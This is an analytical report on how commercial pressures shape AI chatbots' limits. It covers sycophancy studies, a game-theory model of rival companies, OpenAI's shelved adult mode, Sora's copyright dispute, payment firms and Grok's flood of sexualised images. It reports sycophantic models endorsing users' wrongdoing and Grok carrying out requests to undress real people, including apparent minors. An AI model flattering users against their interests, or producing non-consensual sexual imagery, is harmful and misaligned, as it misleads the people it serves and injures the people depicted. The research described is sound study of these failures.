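Anthropic has published sycophancy rates for its Claude models in ordinary use. A classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people sought personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic says that after new training, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor when giving relationship guidance. Each company measures sycophancy with its own tests, so we can't use these figures to rank Claude against ChatGPT.

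In an outside test, GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, still showed plenty of sycophancy. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had a simulated user repeatedly dispute the model's answers to factual questions. With no special instructions, the model ended up right 59.6% of the time. With a system prompt telling it to put accuracy before agreement, it ended up right 81.9% of the time, so it was capable of much better accuracy than it showed by default.

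### Do people prefer the answers that serve them worse?

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on more than 11,000 requests for advice and statements about doubtful plans. The models endorsed what the user had done or proposed 49% more often than people did. The prompts included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask who was in the wrong. Forum users had ruled against every one of these posters, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

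The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. Those who got the endorsement rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. In the other two experiments, participants read a single reply about an imagined quarrel. Endorsement had larger effects there, increasing participants' sense of being in the right by 43% to 62% and reducing their willingness to make amends by 21% to 28%.

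Participants preferred the chatbot that had this effect on them. Across the experiments, they rated the endorsing answers 9% to 15% higher in quality and said they were about 13% more likely to come back with similar questions. A company that selects models on ratings and return visits would pick the endorsing version. Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem.

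The evidence that the answers served people worse is clearest for the imagined quarrels, where the forum had already judged the behaviour wrong. In the real conflicts, nobody checked who was at fault, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. The experiments also had no neutral chatbot for comparison, and they recorded what people said they would do, not whether they used the chatbot again.

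Another experiment did offer a neutral option. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot and chose which to continue with. They chose the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time, when an even split would have been a third. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

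However, a company seems to gain nothing by making its chatbot more flattering than it already is. Naveed and Fain gave about 400 people one of four versions of a chatbot to discuss policy or improve an email. The accuracy-first version scored lower than the default on respect and satisfaction, but the two versions with added flattery scored no higher than the default. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, even found a slight dislike of extra flattery. Their 1,500 participants rated a more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful on a five-point scale and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. A company may still lose users by making its chatbot blunter than the usual one.

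Conlon and Schwardmann also found less harm than expected. Participants faced choices such as how to invest or how much to give away, and said which way they leaned before talking to a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot's arguments favoured that leaning, yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together than those who had no chat. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82.3% had predicted the opposite. This doesn't contradict the results on quarrels, because a sycophantic adviser can be better than none but worse than a frank one. In this study too, extra sycophancy weakened the benefit.

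### The race as a game between two companies

A company that wants strict limits may still loosen them because it expects a rival to do so. To illustrate this with invented payoffs, suppose two companies each choose strict or loose limits. The first number in each cell is Company A's payoff.

| | Company B strict | Company B loose |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A strict** | 5, 5 | 2, 7 |
| **Company A loose** | 7, 2 | 3, 3 |

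If B is strict, A gets 7 by loosening and 5 by staying strict. If B is loose, A gets 3 by loosening and 2 by staying strict. A does better by loosening in both cases, and so does B, so both loosen and get 3 each, even though they would have got 5 each if both had stayed strict.

Now suppose that loose safety limits cost a company 3 through fines, lawsuits or lost contracts. If its rival is strict, the company gets 7 − 3 = 4 by loosening its limits and 5 by staying strict. If its rival is loose, it gets 3 − 3 = 0 by loosening and 2 by staying strict. Both companies therefore stay strict, and neither incurs the penalty.

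With a smaller penalty of 1.5, each company does best by doing the opposite of the other. Against a strict rival, loosening brings 5.5 and staying strict brings 5. Against a loose rival, loosening brings only 1.5 and staying strict brings 2. The market therefore settles with one permissive company and one strict one. Sexual content in early 2026 looked a little like this, with xAI selling what OpenAI had decided to hold back, though the two companies also faced different penalties.

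Companies compete repeatedly, which can help keep limits strict. Suppose each company stays strict until the other loosens, then stays loose for good. A company that loosens first gains 2 in that round and loses 2 in every later one, so it has no reason to loosen if it values each round at least half as much as the one before. This works only if the companies can see each other's limits, and nobody outside OpenAI could see how much weight it gave to thumbs-up votes.

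### Does the market behave like the game?

The assumption that looser limits win users is only partly true. HH won its A/B test but failed within days, and the experiments suggest that users have little demand for more flattery than chatbots already give them. ChatGPT also kept growing after GPT-5 became less validating. It had 500 million weekly users at the time of the rollback, about 800 million in late 2025 and a billion in 2026. It might have grown faster with a warmer model, as Turley evidently feared.

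If companies were still competing to please users, their models should be getting more sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but this tendency has shown no upward trend since 2024. They conclude that companies may already be supplying as much sycophancy as users like. The result also roughly matches the game after every company has loosened its limits, when all of them are in the bottom right cell and have no reason to move. The test covers first replies about economic and social choices, so it might miss a change in how models treat a lonely person after three hours of conversation.

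The payoff of 3 when both companies have loose limits is the hardest number to defend. It depends on the assumption that loose limits across the industry hurt the companies, through lost trust or harsh new laws. If they mostly hurt users, and people chat more everywhere, each company might get 6 instead. The companies would then have no common interest in restraint, and an agreement between them would not help users. Only someone outside the industry would have a reason to impose the penalty.

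### Testing time and clauses about rivals

A company in a hurry can also shorten its testing. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to examine new models, compared with months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work faster and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Both accounts may be accurate, because an automated test can run in hours but covers only what someone has thought to measure. HH had passed its safety tests, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, and spending more days on the existing tests would not have added one.

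Some companies' safety rules take their rivals' behavior into account. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers severe dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Its April 2025 version said that OpenAI might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully add to the overall danger. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 had a similar provision, and neither provision applies to flattery or erotica.

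The argument for such a clause is that once a rival has released something dangerous, one company's restraint protects few people and may leave the market to the least careful developer. In the game, the clause also acts as a threat to loosen in return, so a rival that loosens can expect a payoff of 3 instead of 7. But the same clause lets one reckless company lower the standard for everyone. OpenAI would also judge for itself whether its adjustment added to the danger, at a time when it was losing customers by waiting.

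### Advertising

In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT for American adults on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan. A subscriber pays the same monthly fee for one conversation or a hundred, whereas advertising income grows with each conversation. Advertising therefore gives a company a stronger reason to keep people talking, even if advertisers don't influence the answers.

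OpenAI said that advertisements would not affect ChatGPT's answers or appear near sensitive subjects such as mental health, that it would not sell conversations to advertisers, and that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. An outsider can check fairly easily whether advertisements appear beside a conversation about depression, but can't check what criteria a team uses to choose between two versions of a model. Anthropic responded in February by promising to keep Claude free of advertisements, partly because they create an incentive to optimise for time spent. It advertised the promise, so in this case a company competed for users by being stricter.

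### What adult users choose

OpenAI says it aims for "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson Hannah Wong told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company looks at whether people return because that shows the product is useful. This is partly reasonable, since people do abandon useless tools. But when OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people for a month, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or unhappy people may talk to chatbots more. Either way, a high return rate can't by itself show that users are doing well.

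The companies also reply that adults may decide for themselves what kind of chatbot they want. OpenAI's staff argued about this as early as 2020, over Replika, an app whose users fell in love with chatbots built on OpenAI's technology. Some employees thought the app too risky for vulnerable people, while others said adults should be free to use it. OpenAI and Replika stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its models for adult content. By October 2025 OpenAI had moved towards letting adults choose. It offered ChatGPT in "candid", "quirky" and "friendly" personalities and planned erotica for adults, which it later shelved.

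Respect for choice is a stronger argument when people know what they are choosing. Many who preferred the sycophantic chatbot in the three-way test did so because they felt understood, and they didn't claim its advice was better. That looks like an informed preference for company. Conlon and Schwardmann also suggest that people learn to discount flattery. But people can't consent to flattery they mistake for an impartial opinion, and participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues often called the endorsing chatbot "objective" or "honest". Those who thought their adviser was objective were swayed more.

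A chatbot can also be warm without agreeing with the user. Cheng and colleagues varied both the tone and the verdict of the replies, and found that a friendly tone did not significantly change how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. A company could therefore offer a warm personality to people who miss GPT-4o and train it to disagree as often as the cold one. Publishing a sycophancy score for each personality would let customers check whether the company had done this.

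## Which commercial forces make companies refuse more?

A chatbot company depends on investors, staff, business customers and the firms that process its card payments, and film studios can sue it. Any of them can make loose limits expensive. In the game between two companies, a large enough penalty for loosening limits kept both strict, and commercial partners can sometimes impose such a penalty without a law. They do this to protect their own interests, which only partly overlap with those of the people harmed by the outputs.

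### ChatGPT's adult mode

On 14 October 2025 Sam Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults from December. He wrote that OpenAI had made the chatbot too restrictive while trying to protect people with mental health problems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ Yet Again*. OpenAI also had a commercial motive. Altman suggested that erotica would help growth and revenue, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026) noted that people were reportedly spending less time on ChatGPT.

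Some of the first objections were also commercial. Fortune (2025) reported that the investor Mark Cuban predicted parents wouldn't trust the age check and would move their children to other chatbots. Altman replied to his critics the next day that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world". He compared the plan to age ratings for films, according to Fortune (2025).

Altman hadn't warned his staff about the post. Hours earlier, OpenAI had introduced a council of eight outside experts on wellbeing and AI. When the company briefed them on the erotica feature in January 2026, they opposed it unanimously. They argued that erotica could make people emotionally dependent on ChatGPT, and that minors would find ways to access it. One member, thinking of users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach".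 OpenAI had already told the council that it intended to go ahead anyway.

OpenAI employees worried that ChatGPT's "adult mode" could lead to compulsive use, a drift towards more extreme material and the loss of real relationships. As precautions, OpenAI planned to limit the feature to text, with no erotic images, voice or video, and said it was training models to discourage exclusive emotional dependence, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT 'Adult Mode' Rollout Amid Internal Pushback and Tech Issues*.

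OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and teaching them to write some of it was harder than the company had expected. The Next Web reported that when engineers used sexual training data, the models also produced scenes of bestiality and incest that were difficult to filter out. A likely reason is that the earlier training had taught the models to avoid sex in general, rather than each kind of scene separately, so weakening that avoidance for lawful erotica also weakened it for other sexual content.

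OpenAI missed the December date and moved the launch to the first quarter of 2026. In early March it postponed the feature again, this time without a new date, and on 26 March it confirmed that the plan was on hold indefinitely.

### How many minors would have got through?

The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's age-prediction system at one point classified about 12% of minors as adults. About 100 million people under 18 were using ChatGPT each week, so the system would have treated roughly 12 million of them as adults.

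The 12 million figure isn't an estimate of how many teenagers would have read erotica. Many would never have asked for it, and a further identity check might have stopped others. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that the app's code pointed to age verification for the feature, whereas The Next Web says OpenAI was relying on prediction rather than hard identity checks. The figure isn't a strict maximum either, because a teenager can also borrow a parent's account.

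OpenAI replied that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. The reply is fair, but a normal error rate still affects many people when 100 million minors use the product. Even at 1%, the system would have misjudged a million minors a week.

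OpenAI could have set a stricter threshold, but that would have misclassified more adults as teenagers. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users in March 2026, so about 800 million were adults. If a stricter threshold had wrongly flagged 5% of them (an invented figure), 40 million would have had to prove their age or accept the teenage version. That would have been awkward for OpenAI, which had promoted the feature with the slogan "treat adult users like adults".

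### Why did OpenAI shelve it?

In early March, OpenAI said it was delaying ChatGPT's adult mode to work on things that mattered to more users, such as intelligence and personality, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*. Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* reported that when the company shelved the feature three weeks later, it also cited the need for research and its wish to drop "side quests".

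The claim about priorities is believable because OpenAI also scaled back shopping inside ChatGPT in the same few days that it closed Sora, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Gus Hurwitz of the University of Pennsylvania told Axios he would look at the decision first as "simply a pure business decision".

But this doesn't explain why a feature Altman had expected to make money ranked so low. Some investors doubted that the revenue would justify the risk to OpenAI's reputation. The scandal over Grok's sexual images had frightened them, according to Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026). OpenAI also faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to deaths, and that week it told investors the lawsuits were among the top risks to its business. Most companies would give low priority to a project with modest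 revenue, serious legal risk and unsolved engineering problems, so "other priorities" and "pressure from investors" may be largely the same explanation.

The order of events gives a little evidence about who had influence. The council's unanimous vote in January didn't stop the project, and it came too late to explain the missed December date. Technical trouble is a more likely cause of that first delay. The council may have mattered more in March, when the press published its warning and others could quote it. One senior employee left over the feature and told the Financial Times that AI shouldn't replace friends or family.

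OpenAI has not formally cancelled the adult mode. In September 2026 the Brazilian newspaper A Crítica reported that the mode had no launch date and that ChatGPT still restricted requests for erotica. OpenAI does not appear to have launched it by early December.

TechRadar's *ChatGPT has delayed the roll out of its adult mode again* pointed out that people who want erotic chatbots can find them elsewhere. The futurist Tracey Follows told Axios that as large companies retreated, the market would open to smaller, "more entrepreneurial" ones. Pressure from investors kept ChatGPT strict, but it may also have sent some customers to companies with less reputation to lose.

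### Sora and the film studios

Rights holders got OpenAI to change its policy within days. The company launched the Sora app on 30 September 2025 with Sora 2, the model that made its videos. Jackson (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Will Not Recreate Your Copyrighted Character* that copyrighted characters could appear unless their owners opted out. OpenAI had chosen an opt-in rule for the likenesses of living users.

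OpenAI's Sora app quickly filled with characters from *South Park*, *SpongeBob* and *Dragon Ball Z* and rose to the top of Apple's App Store charts. Mark Lemley of Stanford Law School told CNBC's *AI Sam Altman and the Sora copyright gamble* (2025) that OpenAI was exposing itself to "quite a lot of copyright lawsuits". On 3 October, three days after the launch, Altman promised rights holders more control, "similar to the opt-in model for likeness", in a post that Cartoon Brew printed in full. According to The Decoder, users noticed around the same time that Sora apparently blocked prompts mentioning *South Park*.

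Altman's post is good evidence that rights holders influenced the change, since he credited their feedback. He described many of them as excited about "interactive fan fiction" and offered to share revenue. But the Motion Picture Association, the studios' trade body, insisted in its 6 October statement, *MPA Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recent Release of Sora 2* (2025), that OpenAI, not rights holders, was responsible for preventing infringement.

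Opt-out and opt-in rules differ most for people who never contact OpenAI. An opt-out rule lets Sora use the characters of an illustrator who has never heard of it, whereas an opt-in rule requires the illustrator's permission first. A large studio can manage either system with a few lawyers, so a true opt-in rule would probably help small creators more than the studios that demanded it.

Sora users made videos of dead people, who couldn't opt in, including Martin Luther King Jr., Robin Williams and Stephen Hawking. King's daughter Bernice complained that people were using his image in a "demeaning, disjointed" way, according to Fortune (2025). On 16 October OpenAI and the King estate announced that the company had paused videos of him. OpenAI acknowledged "strong free speech interests in depicting historical figures" but said that families should ultimately have control, as CP24 (2025) reported.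 Other estates could ask for a similar pause.

OpenAI's rule was still opt-out, so each family had to act. The complaint was about degrading videos, but the rule let a family block other videos too. A ban on only degrading videos would have let a teacher re-create one of King's marches, but OpenAI would then have had to decide which videos were degrading, which was harder than giving the family a veto.

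In December Disney agreed to let Sora users make videos with more than 200 of its characters for three years. The licence covered animated, masked and creature characters but excluded actors' likenesses and voices. Disney also planned to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. Rights holders had earlier pressed OpenAI to block such characters. Their pressure mostly changed who could permit a fan video of Darth Vader, and did not change how dangerous the video was.

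The deal collapsed when OpenAI announced Sora's closure on 24 March 2026. People from OpenAI and Disney had met to work together the evening before, and Disney's team heard the news 30 minutes after that meeting, according to Reuters' *OpenAI announces to shut down AI video app Sora* (2026). The deal had never closed, and no money had changed hands.

Cost explains Sora's closure better than copyright does. Sora used computing power that other teams wanted. Semafor's *OpenAI shuts down Sora gaming app* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that the videos cost OpenAI $15 million a day. At that rate, Disney's $1 billion would have lasted about 67 days. Closing the app stopped people from making new deepfakes with it but did nothing for people hurt by earlier videos. Field's *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator* (2026) reports that civil society groups complained about this lack of redress.

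### Payment firms and app stores

A website that accepts cards needs a payment processor, which must follow the rules of networks such as Visa and Mastercard. The networks can penalise the banks and processors behind a site that breaks those rules. If a processor kept 0.5% of a site's $10 million in annual sales, it would earn $50,000 a year, which a single fine or a few weeks of legal work could wipe out. So dropping the site may be cheaper than finding out whether its content is lawful.

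In May 2025, Civitai, a website where people share image-generating models, lost its card processor because it allowed AI-generated adult content. The same month, under pressure from payment firms, it banned all models and images depicting real people, including harmless portraits. Its rules had already prohibited sexual images of real people. That rule was harder to enforce than a ban on the models themselves, because a user could download a model of an actress and another for pornography, then combine them at home, where Civitai couldn't see the result.

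The company faced legal pressure as well as payment pressure. On 19 May, a few days before the ban, President Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which criminalises publishing non-consensual intimate images. The ban moved some of the problem to Hugging Face, another site for sharing models, where 404 Media later found more than 5,000 models of real people that users had reuploaded.

App stores could in principle do even more damage, because an iPhone user has few other ways to install an app. On 9 January 2026 three Democratic senators, Ron Wyden, Ed Markey and Ben Ray Luján, asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their stores over Grok's sexual images, arguing that the apps broke the stores' rules. Both apps stayed available, but the stores may still have acted, since a store can demand changes in private before it removes an app.

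Later that month the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, published a list of lesser-known apps that could undress people in photographs, and the two stores removed dozens of them. So the stores were willing to enforce their rules against small developers. Removing X would have angered millions of customers and an owner who often sues. xAI had already sued Apple in August 2025, alleging that the App Store favoured ChatGPT over Grok. A ban could have become evidence in that case, though we can only guess whether this influenced Apple.

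### Business customers and insurers

Businesses rarely publish the conditions they set for an AI supplier, so the Disney deal is unusually informative. Disney was going to be a major customer of OpenAI as well as an investor and a licensor. In the announcement, OpenAI (2025) committed to "age-appropriate policies and other reasonable controls", and both companies promised robust controls against illegal or harmful content. These phrases are too general to show that Disney demanded any particular refusal, and the companies still had to negotiate the final contracts when they announced the deal.

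The evidence that OpenAI wanted business customers is stronger than the evidence that those customers objected to erotica. Axios described businesses as OpenAI's clearest source of revenue and linked the company's retreat from adult content to that market, but named no customer who had threatened to leave. OpenAI may just have guessed that cautious corporate buyers would object.

The evidence from insurers is clearer because they publish some of their standard wording. Verisk, which drafts such wording for American insurers, offered them optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion covering almost any use of AI. If the online shop's support bot falsely called a customer a thief, an ordinary policy might cover the defamation claim, but with an exclusion the shop would have to pay.

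An insurance exclusion for AI makes a chatbot's harmful answers more expensive for the shop that uses it. This gives the shop a reason to add filters or choose a more cautious model, though the exclusion doesn't specify what the bot must refuse. An insurer that does cover AI could go further and make particular safeguards a condition of the policy, much as fire insurers ask for sprinklers.

### Whom do these pressures protect?

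Critics can object that commercial pressure protects brands and property better than it protects private victims, and Sora gives them some support. Studios got a promise of change in three days, while the King family got theirs in a little over two weeks. Potential damages help explain the faster response to the studios. US courts can award up to $150,000 for each registered work that someone wilfully infringes, even without proof of financial loss, so a studio with 200 such works could ask for up to $30 million. A private person shown in a humiliating video has to discover it before they can act.

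However, Sora's rules at launch were stricter about living people, including unknown ones, than about cartoon characters. Civitai's ban also covered private individuals who had no brand to defend and no influence over a payment firm. The objection is most convincing about enforcement. A studio can pay staff to search for violations and lawyers to complain about them, whereas a private individual depends on the AI company's filters. If that company is as large as X, the individual can't count on an app store to step in either.

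Free-speech advocates complain that payment firms can suppress lawful work without answering to anyone. In July 2025 the online game shop itch.io hid all its adult games from search while it reviewed them, because payment firms had raised concerns. Valve, which runs the larger shop Steam, removed some games. Mastercard said it hadn't required restrictions on any game, but Valve replied that processors had cited Mastercard's rule about damage to its brand. A game designer whose work disappeared couldn't tell which company had made the decision or appeal against it.

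Payment firms may reasonably refuse to profit from abuse, and no bank should have to serve every website. But a business can usually replace a chatbot supplier, whereas losing access to Visa and Mastercard means losing most of its customers. Because the card networks have that much power, they should publish their rules and offer a way to appeal.

It also calls for narrower rules. Since 2021 Mastercard has required banks that serve adult sites to make sure the sites document the consent of the people shown. A similar rule for Civitai would have allowed a model of someone who had consented and blocked a model of a classmate who hadn't. It would still have blocked political satire, because few politicians would consent to being mocked. A fair rule would therefore need an exception for satire.

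## How did Grok come to produce millions of sexualised images, and what followed?

xAI had spent most of a year preparing Grok to handle sexual material by the time three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores in January 2026. Much of what we know about that year comes from Siddiqui and colleagues, who obtained internal documents and interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI, some of whom spoke anonymously. American cities and states have since made further allegations in lawsuits that courts have not yet decided.

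### Decisions during 2025

xAI sent its waiver about disturbing content to the staff who train Grok in spring 2025, a few weeks before Elon Musk left his post in the US government. Two former employees confirmed receiving it. Grok then ranked dozens of places below ChatGPT among Apple's free apps, and Musk pressed for more users when he returned. We know of his favoured measure, "user active seconds", only from two unnamed people.

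Weeks later xAI released Ani, a flirtatious anime-style companion. In the source code the reporters obtained, the company instructed Ani to be sexual, jealous and possessive, and to expect the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION".

xAI also changed what its human raters could label. Three people said the company had at first told several teams to skip sexual material, so that Grok would not learn to make it. Two people said this had changed by the summer. One person who worked on the image generator was told that labelling AI-made nudes was fine. The same person often saw requests to undress someone and estimated that Grok carried out about 90% of them, but that is one worker's impression, not a measured rate.

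According to two people, xAI's AI safety team had two or three members for most of 2025, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens. Vergnolle attributes this figure to internal documents, but Siddiqui and colleagues cite only the two people. The team's job was to prevent major harms such as cyberweapons, so its size is only indirect evidence about the checks on images. Two people said safety staff at X repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. In early December, three senior employees who oversaw product safety, AI safety and model behaviour announced they were leaving.

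xAI had public warnings too. It launched its image and video generator, Grok Imagine, on 4 August 2025 with a "spicy" mode for sexual content, according to the City of Baltimore's *Mayor and City Council of Baltimore v. X Corp* (2026), a court complaint. The next day a reporter for The Verge found that it made topless videos of the singer Taylor Swift, although the reporter had not asked for nudity.

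In December xAI built its editing tools into X. Elsewhere, someone who wanted to digitally undress a classmate in a photo had to copy the photo, find a tool and then post the result. On X the photo, the tool and the audience were in one place, and Grok's replies were public by default. David Thiel, a former chief technology officer of the Stanford Internet Observatory, called Grok "completely unlike" other image-altering services.

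Virginia, which sued in November 2026, alleges that the companies deliberately removed standard safeguards to promote a lagging product, according to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026). The state points to published system prompts in which xAI instructed Grok to "assume good intent" and placed few limits on sexual content. The companies can hardly dispute the prompts' wording, but the motive is still an allegation.

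If the two people who described the warnings are right, managers were told that the tool could produce sexual pictures of people who hadn't consented, and launched it anyway. xAI's written policy prohibited such pictures, and the evidence that the company was trying to increase engagement doesn't show that anyone there decided to allow them.

### How many images were there?

On 31 December 2025 Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. The City of Baltimore, citing The New York Times, says Grok produced about 300,000 images in total on X in the nine days before his post and nearly 600,000 a day afterwards. The city treats the post as advertising for the tool. But users had already begun making such pictures, so we can't tell how much of the increase the post caused.

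The best-known estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that campaigns against online abuse. It randomly sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted on X between 29 December and 8 January. About 65% of the sample was sexualised, which scales up to roughly 3 million images in 11 days. About 100 of the sampled images appeared to show sexualised children, which scales up to roughly 23,000.

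Sampling error alone would shift the 3 million figure by only about 1%. The estimate for children rests on far fewer pictures, so sampling error could put the true number anywhere from about 18,500 to 27,500. How the pictures were classified is a bigger source of doubt. CCDH used an AI tool to help decide which images were sexualised. It didn't examine users' requests or the original photographs, so it couldn't tell how many pictures showed real people who had not agreed, rather than invented people or users who had edited photos of themselves. It also left out anything made in the separate Grok app.

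Vergnolle describes the 23,000 pictures as CSAM, but CCDH described them as appearing to depict children. A court would have to apply a legal definition to each picture, and these definitions vary by country. Some of the pictures may well qualify, while others may degrade a child without meeting the definition. Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images" from Grok. That could be true even if CCDH's estimate is right, because a picture can be sexualised without nudity.

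Other counts are lower but in the same range. The New York Times estimated at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, or about 200,000 a day. CCDH's estimate was about 270,000 a day, but it also included images of men and children. An analysis reported by Bloomberg found about 6,700 images an hour, or roughly 160,000 a day.

Meanwhile, average daily downloads of the Grok app were 72% higher from 1 to 19 January than in the same part of December, according to Siddiqui and colleagues, who cited figures from the market research firm Sensor Tower. Grok entered Apple's top ten, and Musk boasted about its ranking.

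The timing fits the idea that the scandal brought in users, but several other things changed at once. xAI had just expanded its image tools, Musk was promoting a new model, and many people had new phones after Christmas. From 8 January, people without an X subscription had another reason to download the app, where the image tools were still free. Comparing downloads of ChatGPT and Gemini in the same weeks would show how much of the rise was seasonal. Still, the figures make it unlikely that xAI restricted Grok because customers were leaving.

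### What did each fix leave open?

On 1 and 2 January, posts on Grok's account acknowledged "lapses in safeguards" and promised improvements. Baltimore treats these posts as an admission by the companies. But one post ends with its own character count, which suggests the chatbot generated it. That makes it weak evidence of what any manager thought.

On 8 January X limited Grok's image generation on X to paying subscribers. Subscribers could still make sexual pictures of real people, and everyone else could use the Grok app or website. Free users who were turned away saw a notice with an invitation to subscribe, and Virginia argues that the change "simply made that generation profitable". The paywall probably did reduce abuse on X, partly because paying users are easier to identify.

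About a week later, X blocked edits that put real people into revealing clothing. The block also covered subscribers, according to Politis' *'X' Rated*. X said it had removed sexualised Grok images of children and banned the users who made them. The block applied only to Grok on X, and on 15 January WIRED and The Washington Post reported that the separate Grok app could still digitally undress people in photos.

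Siddiqui and colleagues found that users in the United States could still make such pictures in the app after X and xAI announced their country-by-country limits. Such limits usually depend on the user's location, not the victim's. If X's limits work that way, British law would not protect a woman in Leeds from a stranger in a country with no such law.

Later tests found more gaps. Reuters got sexualised images from Grok even after telling it that the people shown had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). In June WIRED found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Some may have been old pictures that the company had failed to delete. Popular AI's *Two states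 are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (2026) reports that Virginia's investigators got inconsistent results shortly before the state sued.

But even officials who criticised the company accepted that the January measures had some effect. *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood*, the DC Attorney General's statement about a letter from 35 attorneys general, says the measures "appear to have reduced the volume" of such images. They seem to have ended the flood on X without making the abuse impossible.

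### The company's defence

In early January X's Safety account warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune. The company took the same position on 23 November, when it said users had deliberately got around its safeguards and that it had since tightened them. SpaceX's AI unit has brought at least three federal lawsuits against users. It accuses one of them, a 67-year-old man, of using Grok to sexualise pictures of adults and children, according to 24matins' *Un utilisateur de Grok poursuivi par xAI* (2026).

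This defence has some force, because users asked for the pictures, many of them probably broke the law, and no safeguard stops a determined person every time. Musk also said that "adversarial hacking" sometimes produces unexpected results, but that might explain the images made by a few clever attackers, not well over 100,000 sexualised images a day. Other companies' image generators had badly behaved users too and did not fill a social network with such pictures. A court could also punish a user for making the images and still find that the company misled the public about its safeguards.

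### How did governments respond?

| Authority | Started in 2026 | Legal basis | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|---|
| French prosecutors | 2 January | Criminal law | Investigating judges took over on 7 May |
| Indonesia and Malaysia | January | Powers to block online services | Access restored by early February |
| Ofcom (UK) | 12 January | Platform's duties on illegal content | Investigation narrowed on 14 October, still open |
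| California | January | Laws on intimate images and CSAM | Investigation opened |
| 35 attorneys general (US) | January | State and federal law on intimate images and CSAM | Letter of demands sent |
| Canada's privacy commissioner | January | Privacy law | Breach found on 11 June |
| European Commission | 26 January | Digital Services Act | Undecided on 3 December |
| Information Commissioner's Office (UK) | 3 February | Data protection law | Investigation opened |
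| Ireland's Data Protection Commission | February | Data protection law | Investigation opened |
| Baltimore | 24 March | Consumer protection | Lawsuit filed |
| Virginia and Oregon | 23 November | Consumer protection | Lawsuits filed |

Blocking was the fastest remedy. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok within about two weeks of the first reports and restored access after the company promised better safeguards. A government can block a service without first proving a case in court. But a block also shuts out people who use the chatbot for homework, and a government could use the same power against a chatbot whose output is critical of it.

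Two French members of parliament complained to prosecutors on 2 January, and the prosecutors added the images to an existing investigation of X, according to itmania.hu's *Franciaország nyomozást indít az AI által lemeztelenített nők deepfake-jei ügyében*. Police searched X's Paris office on 3 February, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026). Musk did not appear for questioning in April. In May prosecutors asked judges to place him, the former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation, Reuters reported in *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). Being placed under formal investigation comes before any trial and is not a finding of guilt. Le Monde, cited by Vergnolle, reported that prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value.

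Ofcom contacted X on 5 January, three days before the paywall (Ofcom, 2026), so X already knew of the regulator's interest when it made its first change. The formal investigation came later. Ofcom planned to test Grok on X with its own accounts in February and March, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. While gathering evidence, Ofcom found that some users who hadn't verified their age could reach pornography on X. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) says that X corrected this, and that in October Ofcom set aside the questions about children's access to concentrate on illegal content. Ofcom had not announced even a provisional decision by then. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to make payment firms and advertisers withdraw from a site.

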